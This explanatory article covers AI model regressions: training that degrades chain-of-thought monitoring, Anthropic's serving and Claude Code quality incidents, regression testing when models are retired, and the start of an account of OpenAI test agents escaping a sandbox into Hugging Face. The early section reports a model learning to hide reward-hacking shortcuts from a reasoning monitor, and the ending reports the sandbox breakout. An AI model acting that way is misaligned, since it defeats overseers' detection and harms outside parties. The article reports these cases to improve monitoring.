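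*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still calls the cause an open question. It also cites work showing that changing the judge or the cut-off score substantially changes the measured rate, even for identical answers. The percentages above are therefore safer for comparing models within one study than across studies. They also don't settle what happened with the goblins, because Betley and colleagues trained on example answers, while the Nerdy signal worked through reinforcement learning.

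### When training makes a model's reasoning less informative

A training change can also affect the text that developers read to check on a model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor, usually another model, can search that text for signs of misconduct such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

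A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which training acted on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

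If a model loses points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the loss by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without writing about them. Training encourages either one. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

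Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning and no others. It would catch 888 of 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run. If the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, as the telltale features in the solutions did, there would be 1,260 at the end and the monitor would catch 801. The team would see alarms fall by about 10% and might conclude that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, but the number of undetected shortcuts would have grown from 112 to 459.

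GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward had similarly undermined its A/B test by training the model on something the test then counted. Here the remedy is to keep the reasoning out of the score and judge shortcuts from the finished work. But other changes besides scoring the reasoning can weaken this kind of monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

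For this reason, a team should retest the monitor whenever the team changes the training. It can collect shortcuts by inspecting the solutions, then count how many the monitor would have found from the reasoning alone. In Google's run, the share of shortcuts that even a perfect reader of the reasoning would have found fell from 89% to 64%.

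## Two periods of worse answers from Claude caused by the software around the model

Training caused the problems in both ChatGPT cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described two periods when Claude's answers got worse although its weights stayed the same. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the software that runs the model on Anthropic's servers. The faults in March and April 2026 were in Claude Code, a program that lets Claude read, edit and run a programmer's files.

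Anthropic described the earlier period in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and the later one in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026). Both are the company's accounts of its own mistakes, but they are detailed enough to show how each fault got past the checks that should have stopped it.

Claude comes in several sizes, from the small Haiku through Sonnet to the large Opus. In 2025 Anthropic ran these models on three kinds of chip and sold access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It wanted users to get equally good answers everywhere, so its engineers had to check each change to the serving code on every platform and configuration.

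### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was setting up servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, a routing error sent some shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers configured for long texts did worse on short ones.

The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

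The misrouting affected some users more than others. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages probably went there too. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague asking the same questions noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

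An offline evaluation could hardly have caught this fault, because it was in how requests reached the servers. A tester who sent questions to a correctly configured server would have got good answers. Engineers also had little reason to treat the load-balancing change as a change to the model, since such a change normally affects speed. A team watching for delays and error messages would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September.

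### Stray characters in the answers

On 25 August Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 had the problem until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

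Benchmarks missed even a fault this visible, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, if it writes a stray character in the middle of a program, it can run the program, read the error message and delete the character. A benchmark that checks only whether the finished program works will count this as a success, but a user will have waited longer and watched Claude make a mistake it didn't make a week earlier.

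Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The test catches this fault better than a longer benchmark would, because it detects one even if the answer later returns to normal.

### A workaround that had been hiding another fault

The compiler fault affected how the serving code chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Anthropic's code keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of those at random. The model is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, and sorting them takes time.

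In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. Engineers added a workaround.

They later traced the loss to a mismatch between two number formats. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's processor natively works with 32 bits, and the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, may switch some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have agreed were comparing slightly different numbers.

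As a simplified example, suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.4010 and "snow" 0.4006. A 32-bit step puts "rain" first. In the 16-bit format, both numbers become about 0.4004, so the two tie and a step using that format may put "snow" first. If the code assumes both steps have the same top token, it can drop "rain" altogether.

In late August 2025, Anthropic released a rewrite of this code that dealt with the mismatch. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation saves time by accepting some errors among the least likely tokens it returns, which should hardly affect the text. Because of the bug, it sometimes dropped the most probable token, as if "Paris" were missing from the options for completing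 "The capital of France is".

This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many requests are arriving. Wu and Xu's experiment showed that batching can change a model's output through rounding alone. Batch size can also change how the program does the calculation. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes serving code in which the batch size determines how many pieces a sum is split into. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) says that a different batch size can cause the program to use a different low-level routine. A request can therefore produce the same result every time it is run in one batch, but a different result in another.

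Changing the batch size normally changes only the last digits of a result. In Anthropic's case, some batch sizes led to completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An engineer who retried a failed prompt on a machine handling no other requests might never see the problem. The operation also gave correct results on an ordinary computer processor.

The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on and which operations ran before or after it. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that compilers merge neighbouring steps to save time. A tool that reads a value between two steps can stop them from being merged, so the engineer would be inspecting a slightly different program from the one that failed.

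Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after seeing user reports that fitted the same bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. It also replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, after finding during the investigation that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow.

### Why nobody could see a pattern

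The checks on these changes included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, its score typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points depending on which questions happen to be in the test. A fault that lowers the score by half a point is hard to distinguish from this variation.

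*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive comparison. Both versions answer the same questions, and the tester looks only at those that exactly one version gets right. If the versions are equally good, the old one is as likely as the new one to have got each of these questions right.

Suppose the old version gets 8,000 of 10,000 questions right and the new one gets 7,960. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference of 0.4 points is smaller than the typical chance error of about 0.6 points. But if the versions disagree on only 220 questions, with 130 negative flips and 90 improvements, the new version is probably worse, because two equally good versions would produce 130 or more negative flips less than 1% of the time. With this method, Kübler and colleagues could attribute losses as small as 0.3% to a real decline.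 The method can detect a fault only if the questions trigger it and the test runs where the fault is present.

Users were complaining by early August, but their complaints did not fit together either, because the faults affected different models at different times:

| Fault | Model | Approximate dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, much worse from 29 August |
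| Stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Stray characters | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Lost tokens | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| Lost tokens | Opus 3, probably | 26 August to 12 September |

In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 user could get a foreign character, a poor answer or nothing unusual. Fixing one fault did not stop the complaints, because the others continued. On 29 August Anthropic announced that it had rolled back a faulty release for Opus 4.1. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces the notice, whose dates match those of the stray characters. Willison put the length of the problem at 56.5 hours. Also on 29 August, the load-balancing change sent more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anyone who checked whether complaints fell after the rollback could have concluded that it hadn't worked,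 or that the complaints were unrelated to recent changes.

On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident, described the routing error and a separate bug that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by that bug.

Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. An engineer who read a forum post saying that Claude had become careless might therefore be unable to see what Claude had done. The restriction is worth having because people give Claude private documents and company code. Anthropic could still learn something without reading conversations. For example, if it recorded which server handled each request, it could compare the rate of thumbs-down ratings between groups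 of servers. Engineers lacked a clear way to connect reports with individual changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect the load balancing.

### A lower default setting in Claude Code

By 2026 many of Anthropic's heaviest users worked in Claude Code. The program manages the conversation, supplies a system prompt, runs tools for the model and controls settings such as effort, which determines how much the model reasons before it acts. Programmers call this kind of software a harness.

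Anthropic set the default effort to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so on 7 April Anthropic restored it to high. The company now says lowering the default was the wrong trade-off.

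The tests did detect a loss here, and Anthropic accepted it. But a small average loss can hide a large one for some users. Suppose both settings complete 90 of 100 test tasks, and medium effort fails three of the ten harder ones that high effort would complete. The score falls by only three points, but a programmer who gives Claude only hard tasks sees three more failures in every ten. Users' complaints were also hard to interpret, because people who disliked the delays complained before March, people who disliked the mistakes complained afterwards, and satisfied users had little reason to write.

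### Reasoning that disappeared after an hour's break

Claude Code sends the whole conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, to the model with every request. Anthropic caches the results of recent processing so that the model doesn't have to repeat it, but deletes them after a period of inactivity. Resuming an old conversation is therefore slow and uses more of the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) cites an extreme case, described by the head of Claude Code, in which the model would have to reprocess 900,000 tokens.

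On 26 March Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to remove the older reasoning once and then let new reasoning accumulate as usual. Because of a bug, it removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose Claude has worked out that it must not rename a database field because a payroll program reads it, but this conclusion appears only in its reasoning. After the user's lunch break, that reasoning disappears, and Claude may rename the field while tidying the code. It can work out the danger again, but the new reasoning will disappear as well. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive, and were puzzled by its choice of tools.

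The bug also interfered with caching. Stored results can be reused only if the text before them hasn't changed, and Claude Code was now deleting part of that text at each turn. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly. To someone reading the reports, those complaints would not have seemed related to the ones about Claude forgetting things.

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. It failed only after a session had been idle for an hour. Most automated tests last seconds or minutes, so to catch the fault, somebody would have had to think of this case and either wait an hour or set the program's clock forward.

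Such sessions, which Anthropic describes as a corner case, were normal for some people. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. A team could have used its usage records to find out how often people return to a session after an hour, and tested accordingly.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, concerned how messages queue on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

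Afterwards Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer flags harmless changes, and engineers could easily ignore a reviewer that does so often.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

The invented appliance shop got into trouble by telling its chatbot to answer in three sentences or fewer. Anthropic made a similar change on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail.

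Anthropic had tested the prompt internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

It doesn't explain the drop. One plausible reason is that the text a model writes between tool calls can include a plan or a note of new information, so shortening that text leaves the model with less to work from later.

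Anthropic says the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. As in the example of GPT-4o's reward signals, removing any necessary part of such a combination stops the damage. But removing one line at a time can miss two lines that each cause the same damage on their own, because the other line is still there.

Users were unlikely to find this cause because the instruction arrived on the same day as a new model, which was the more obvious explanation. InfoQ also reports that one user still found length instructions in the prompt after the withdrawal. These may have been different instructions, since the ones the user quoted asked for short and concise answers but did not mention 25 words.

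### What users noticed

User reports led Anthropic to both investigations, but diagnosing the problems was slow. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026 and published its explanation seven weeks later. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

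The most thorough complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything, but had begun to edit sooner, with less research. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

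Laurenzo's records were valuable because they described the same kind of work before and after the decline. They also showed the steps Claude took to reach an answer, which a benchmark that marks only the result leaves out. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, challenged her explanation. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying Claude's reasoning but that this had not reduced the reasoning itself, so saved sessions might give the wrong impression. He also acknowledged two changes to how much Claude reasoned, including the lower default effort, which he defended as a "sweet spot" for most users. He did not mention the caching bug, which was active at the time.

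Individual conversations were easier to diagnose. One user supplied the identifiers of five submitted sessions, and bcherny read the sessions and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. He suspected adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in February that lets the model decide how much to reason. The user turned it off and still got poor results.

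Anthropic's April account doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. Laurenzo also described the change in Claude's behaviour as starting in late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic blames. The account may therefore be incomplete, although normal variation or a change in the work could explain some of the difference.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to save money. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. But lower effort and shorter conversations do use less computing power, whatever the reason for them, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. Users could not tell from the answers whether they were seeing a bug or a cost-saving measure, and evidently not all of them saw an announcement in a dialog box.

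### Testing the live service continuously

In 2025 Anthropic promised, as one remedy, to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The team sends questions with known answers through the same routers and servers that handle customers' requests, and tracks the score over time. This tests the load balancing, the real mix of hardware and batches of realistic size. It can also show when a decline began, which helps engineers find the change responsible.

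A rough calculation suggests that in August 2025 the test would probably have raised an alarm in the worst hour but not during the first three weeks. It assumes that the team sends 1,000 questions an hour, that the model normally gets 80% right, and that its score drops by 20 percentage points on requests that go to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 points, too little to notice. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points, about two and a half times the typical chance error. Using the same questions every hour would make the test more sensitive.

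A small test is likely to mislead. Claude Code's harness had a fault in late January 2026, which Thariq of the Claude Code team said Anthropic rolled back within two days. Afterward, people on Hacker News discussed an outside test that ran 50 coding tasks once a day. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of such tasks, recommended 300 tasks and five or ten runs a day. If Claude normally completes 60% of the tasks, a score from 50 tasks has a typical chance error of about seven percentage points.

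Cheaper methods can detect that something has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages over repeated requests. In experiments with small open models, the method could detect a single additional training step. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at one commercial model's prices. The researchers monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months.

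An operator could use such a test on each group of servers and investigate any group that differed from the rest. The test would not show whether the answers had become worse, since an improvement also changes the probabilities. It would also miss a bug that appears only when a long conversation resumes after an hour's break.

### What the 2025 remedies could have caught in 2026

Besides continuous evaluation, Anthropic promised in 2025 to develop tests that better distinguish working from broken implementations of a model, and tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. These were mostly meant for faults in how the servers run a model, so the decline in Claude Code six months later does not by itself show that they failed. In 2026 Anthropic immediately confirmed that the servers were running the model correctly, which narrowed the search for the cause.

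Anthropic already knew that medium effort was less capable, so it didn't need an evaluation to discover this. A better remedy would have been to try the new default on some users first and compare how often they and other users had to correct Claude's work.

Continuous evaluation could have caught the caching bug only if the test ran through Claude Code itself, left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued it for several turns. A test that sent separate questions directly to the model would still have shown good results.

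The length limit is harder to excuse. The fault didn't depend on real users or unusual timing, and a broader set of evaluations found the loss once Anthropic ran it. Anthropic had already learned in 2025 that its standard evaluations could miss what users were noticing, yet it again accepted a limited set of evaluations that showed no regression as sufficient evidence.

The promised tools for investigating feedback also seem to have helped less than intended. Anthropic says in both postmortems that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and in 2026 its staff again could not reproduce the problems at first.

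The April 2026 remedies fit the new faults more closely. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines. It also promises a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make Claude less capable. The waiting period matters for bugs like the caching one, which a canary lasting less than an hour could not reveal.

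Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code. This would remove differences such as the internal message-queue experiment. It might not have exposed the caching bug, though, because the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid the bug from staff who tested the public version. They would have needed to switch that change off to see the bug.

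## Replacing a model with a newer version inside a working application

When Claude and ChatGPT got worse, Anthropic and OpenAI could restore earlier versions of their own models. Many companies instead rent a model from a supplier and build their own prompts and software around it. When the supplier retires that model, they have to move to a successor that nobody has tested on their work.

### Pinning a version, and why it ends

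Suppliers often offer a model under two names. An alias such as gpt-5-mini lets the supplier switch customers to a newer version without any change to their code. A dated name such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed version. Using the dated name, called pinning, lets a company test a newer version before adopting it, but does not protect against changes in the supplier's serving software, like those that affected Claude in 2025.

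A pinned commercial model runs on the supplier's computers, so it stops working when the supplier switches it off, whereas programmers can keep using an old copy of an ordinary software library for years. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a company using the dated version of gpt-5-mini asked whether the undated name would keep working after that version was retired. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions stop working when the model they were built on is shut down.

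OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to keep using a model for longer by buying dedicated capacity. A company that runs an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines can keep it indefinitely.

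For *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced retired models, and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Of these late replacements, 40% were repairs to live systems and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault. Longer notice seems to reduce lateness. For Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Replacing that service also required more rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

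Pinned model names directly caused trouble in only a few cases. Some failures were hard to notice because the software hid the error. One application, for example, returned "Golden Retriever" for every breed identification.

### Counting the answers that a new model loses

Suppose the appliance shop has to replace the model behind its chatbot and tests the successor on 1,000 saved questions. The old model gets 800 right and the new one 840, which looks like a clear improvement. Comparing the results question by question gives a fuller picture:

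| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

A shop's new model fixes 100 of the old model's mistakes but gets 60 questions wrong that the old model answered correctly. These new errors are called negative flips. If most of the negative flips concern pressure-cooker safety, the shop may not want the new model despite its higher score.

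Researchers report the loss in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate for image recognition as a share of all items, here 60/1,000, or 6%. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, applied the idea to language models and found such losses throughout GLUE, a collection of language tests. Others divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5%. This is the chance that an answer that is right now will be wrong after the change. The two rates differ more when the old model is weak. If it had got only 200 questions right, 60 flips would be 6% of all questions but 30% of its right answers.

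To check whether the higher score could be luck, the shop can use the paired comparison that Kübler and colleagues recommend, which needs only the 60 and the 100. In its original form, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947, the test divides the squared difference between the two numbers by their sum:

(60 − 100)² / (60 + 100) = 1,600 / 160 = 10

If the two models were equally good, a result of 10 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the new model is very probably better overall. But the test can't show whether the shop should switch, so somebody still has to read the 60 answers. If 100 answers had flipped in each direction, the result would be zero even though 200 answers had changed between right and wrong.

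### Separating real losses from chance

Some of the 60 flips may also be due to chance. If both models answer a question correctly 70% of the time, trying each once will produce a negative flip 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports that even retraining the same model with a different random seed produced negative flips on at least 1.55% of items.

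To deal with this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, with reasoning switched on. The questions covered graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions. A question counted as a reliable loss only if the difference was statistically clear and the new model's success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower.

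Xu and Wu tested three possible upgrades on three sets of questions. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six the new model was reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. They chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so in an application with easier questions, the new model would probably be worse on a smaller share of them.

With only one answer per question from each model, a tester would have seen 175 negative flips across the nine comparisons, of which only 87 were reliable losses. The tester would also have missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. Repeating the flipped questions would remove many false alarms, but the tester would have to repeat the other questions too to find the missed losses.

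### How much depends on the update and the prompt

Some updates cause few regressions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same two prompts for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with people's. With the simpler prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but 28.0% from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini. With the other prompt, which has the model rate the passage against a list of questions, the GPT update's regression rate was 11.5%, and overall accuracy rose.

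Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that doesn't fit their accuracy figures. Accuracy started at 56% and 60% on the two datasets and fell by more than 20 points on both. Losing 28% of the correct grades would have lowered it by at most 17 points. The figure must be a share of all grades, so the new model got nearly half of the old model's correct grades wrong.

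Going back to an older model causes regressions too. The regression rate was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% when moving back. A company that has used the new version for a while should therefore test a rollback as it would any other change.

A correct answer can also break an application if its format has changed. Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers twice, once strictly and once ignoring small differences in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the tolerant score by only 0.04. A reader might not notice the decline, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

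Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found similar problems across seven Claude models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. The researchers ran only 25 prompts, three to five times each, by hand in Claude's web interface, so their test was too small to show how often such problems occur.

### Predicting which answers will change

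If a company knew which questions a new model was likely to get wrong, it could send them to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signals in six updates of open models, using two multiple-choice, two mathematics and two programming tests. The models had seven to nine billion weights and answered without a reasoning phase, so the results may not apply to today's large commercial models.

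Sheng and Lu measure losses as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. Gemma 2's accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro was 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1's, but it missed 217 of the 880 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly, or 24.7%. On school mathematics, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, or 2.6%. Some of the multiple-choice losses were probably on questions that the old model had answered correctly by guessing.

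The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Other signals compare the two models, for example by measuring how much less probable the new model's answer is under the old model. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one, so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough for school mathematics. On harder mathematics, comparing the models' probabilities improved the prediction for three of the five main updates. (Sheng and Lu treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was much stronger.) Such comparisons helped most often on programming, perhaps because a program can look fluent and still fail its tests. No signal was best for every task and update,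 and combining several rarely helped.

These scores cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and nobody knows whether it would answer a new customer's question correctly. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, confidence scored only 59% to 63%, probably because the new model also has low confidence on many questions that the old one got wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model, using a signal that compares the two models:

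| Update | Test | Lost answers recovered | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Programming | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The old model recovers some answers but misses others that the new one would have got right, so the net effect can be zero or worse. The one clear gain is three problems out of 164, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. Confidence would have recovered more in the first case (40%) and nothing in the third.

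This method is of little use to a company whose supplier is retiring the old model, because the company will soon be unable to send questions back to that model. The signals also depend on internal numbers that most commercial services don't expose.

### Testing what the application needs

A more practical approach is for a company to test every candidate model with a behavioural regression suite, which checks the behaviours an application depends on. Chishti and colleagues, like Alenezi, would hold a candidate to several limits, and they suggest one for each group of risks. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must always have the right format, and no code may fail a security test. They set their own limits by intuition and say that nobody yet has a sound method for choosing limits when outputs vary from run to run.

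Some tests of a new model version don't require anyone to write new correct answers. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding spaces, and checks whether the answer stays the same. In one case, retraining a small language classifier raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%, but among examples that both versions had classified correctly, the share that passed the added-spaces test fell from 69% to 45%. The tool can automatically block a release when it finds a loss like this.

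The company should keep its test suite somewhere it controls. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who had built their tests there had to move them as well.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full model replacement at the software company Verint. The company's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was due to be retired. The team screened possible replacements for privacy, cost, regional availability and similar criteria, which left 11 candidates.

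Two of the candidate models could not reliably produce the XML format that the product requires. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. The team then dropped three models that it could not confidently call more accurate than the old one, and another that was too slow. It also checked for unwanted phrases such as "according to". It chose Qwen3-32B for most requests and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for those that involve files.

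To save time, the team had another model grade the answers, but first compared its grades with people's. On Verint's own test questions, the automatic grader accepted about 90% of right answers but also 38% of wrong ones. The team allowed for these errors and for the small number of questions when it compared candidates. But it compared only overall accuracy, so a candidate could pass even if it no longer gave some of the answers customers relied on.

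The team also tried to adapt its prompt to Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude. This is encouraging for teams replacing a model, but the result covers only one product and one model. Yu and colleagues found that keeping the same prompt can work well for one update and badly for the next.

### What a swap costs

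The code change is usually small. In Kim's sample, the median replacement added 14 lines. The median was 6 lines for applications that only send prompts to a model, but 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. Few projects seem to have tested much, since only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite.

Companies report much more work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, describes an October 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live application in the past year. Among those:

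- 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond changing the model, including 36% who said it took more than a month.
- 13% said it took almost no effort.
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better.
- 45% said either that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

Marshall doesn't give the number of respondents, and the survey had no questions about why companies swapped models or which parts they had to rework. Kim's sample includes many small open-source projects, which may partly explain why the two accounts differ so much. A count of changed lines also leaves out the time people spend testing.

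The work of replacing a model also recurs. Casey and colleagues say that Verint has had to replace retired models about every 12 months in every product built on them. PayPal fine-tuned a model for a shopping assistant during internal testing but later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new model.

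## The July 2026 test that got out of OpenAI's sandbox

Agents, models that use tools to carry out a task, need a sandbox because they can do damage even during a test. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site people use to share models and datasets.

### How engineers build a sandbox

Any one barrier can fail, so engineers combine several:

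| Measure | What it limits | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate virtual machine or container | Damage to the host computer and to other work on it | Little, apart from speed |
| Restricted network | Contact with outside systems | Looking things up, downloading tools |
| Limited credentials (passwords and access keys) | What the agent can open or change | Tasks that need wider permissions |
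| Copies in place of live data | Harm to real records | Recent and untidy data |
| Logging | How long misconduct stays hidden | Little, apart from storage |
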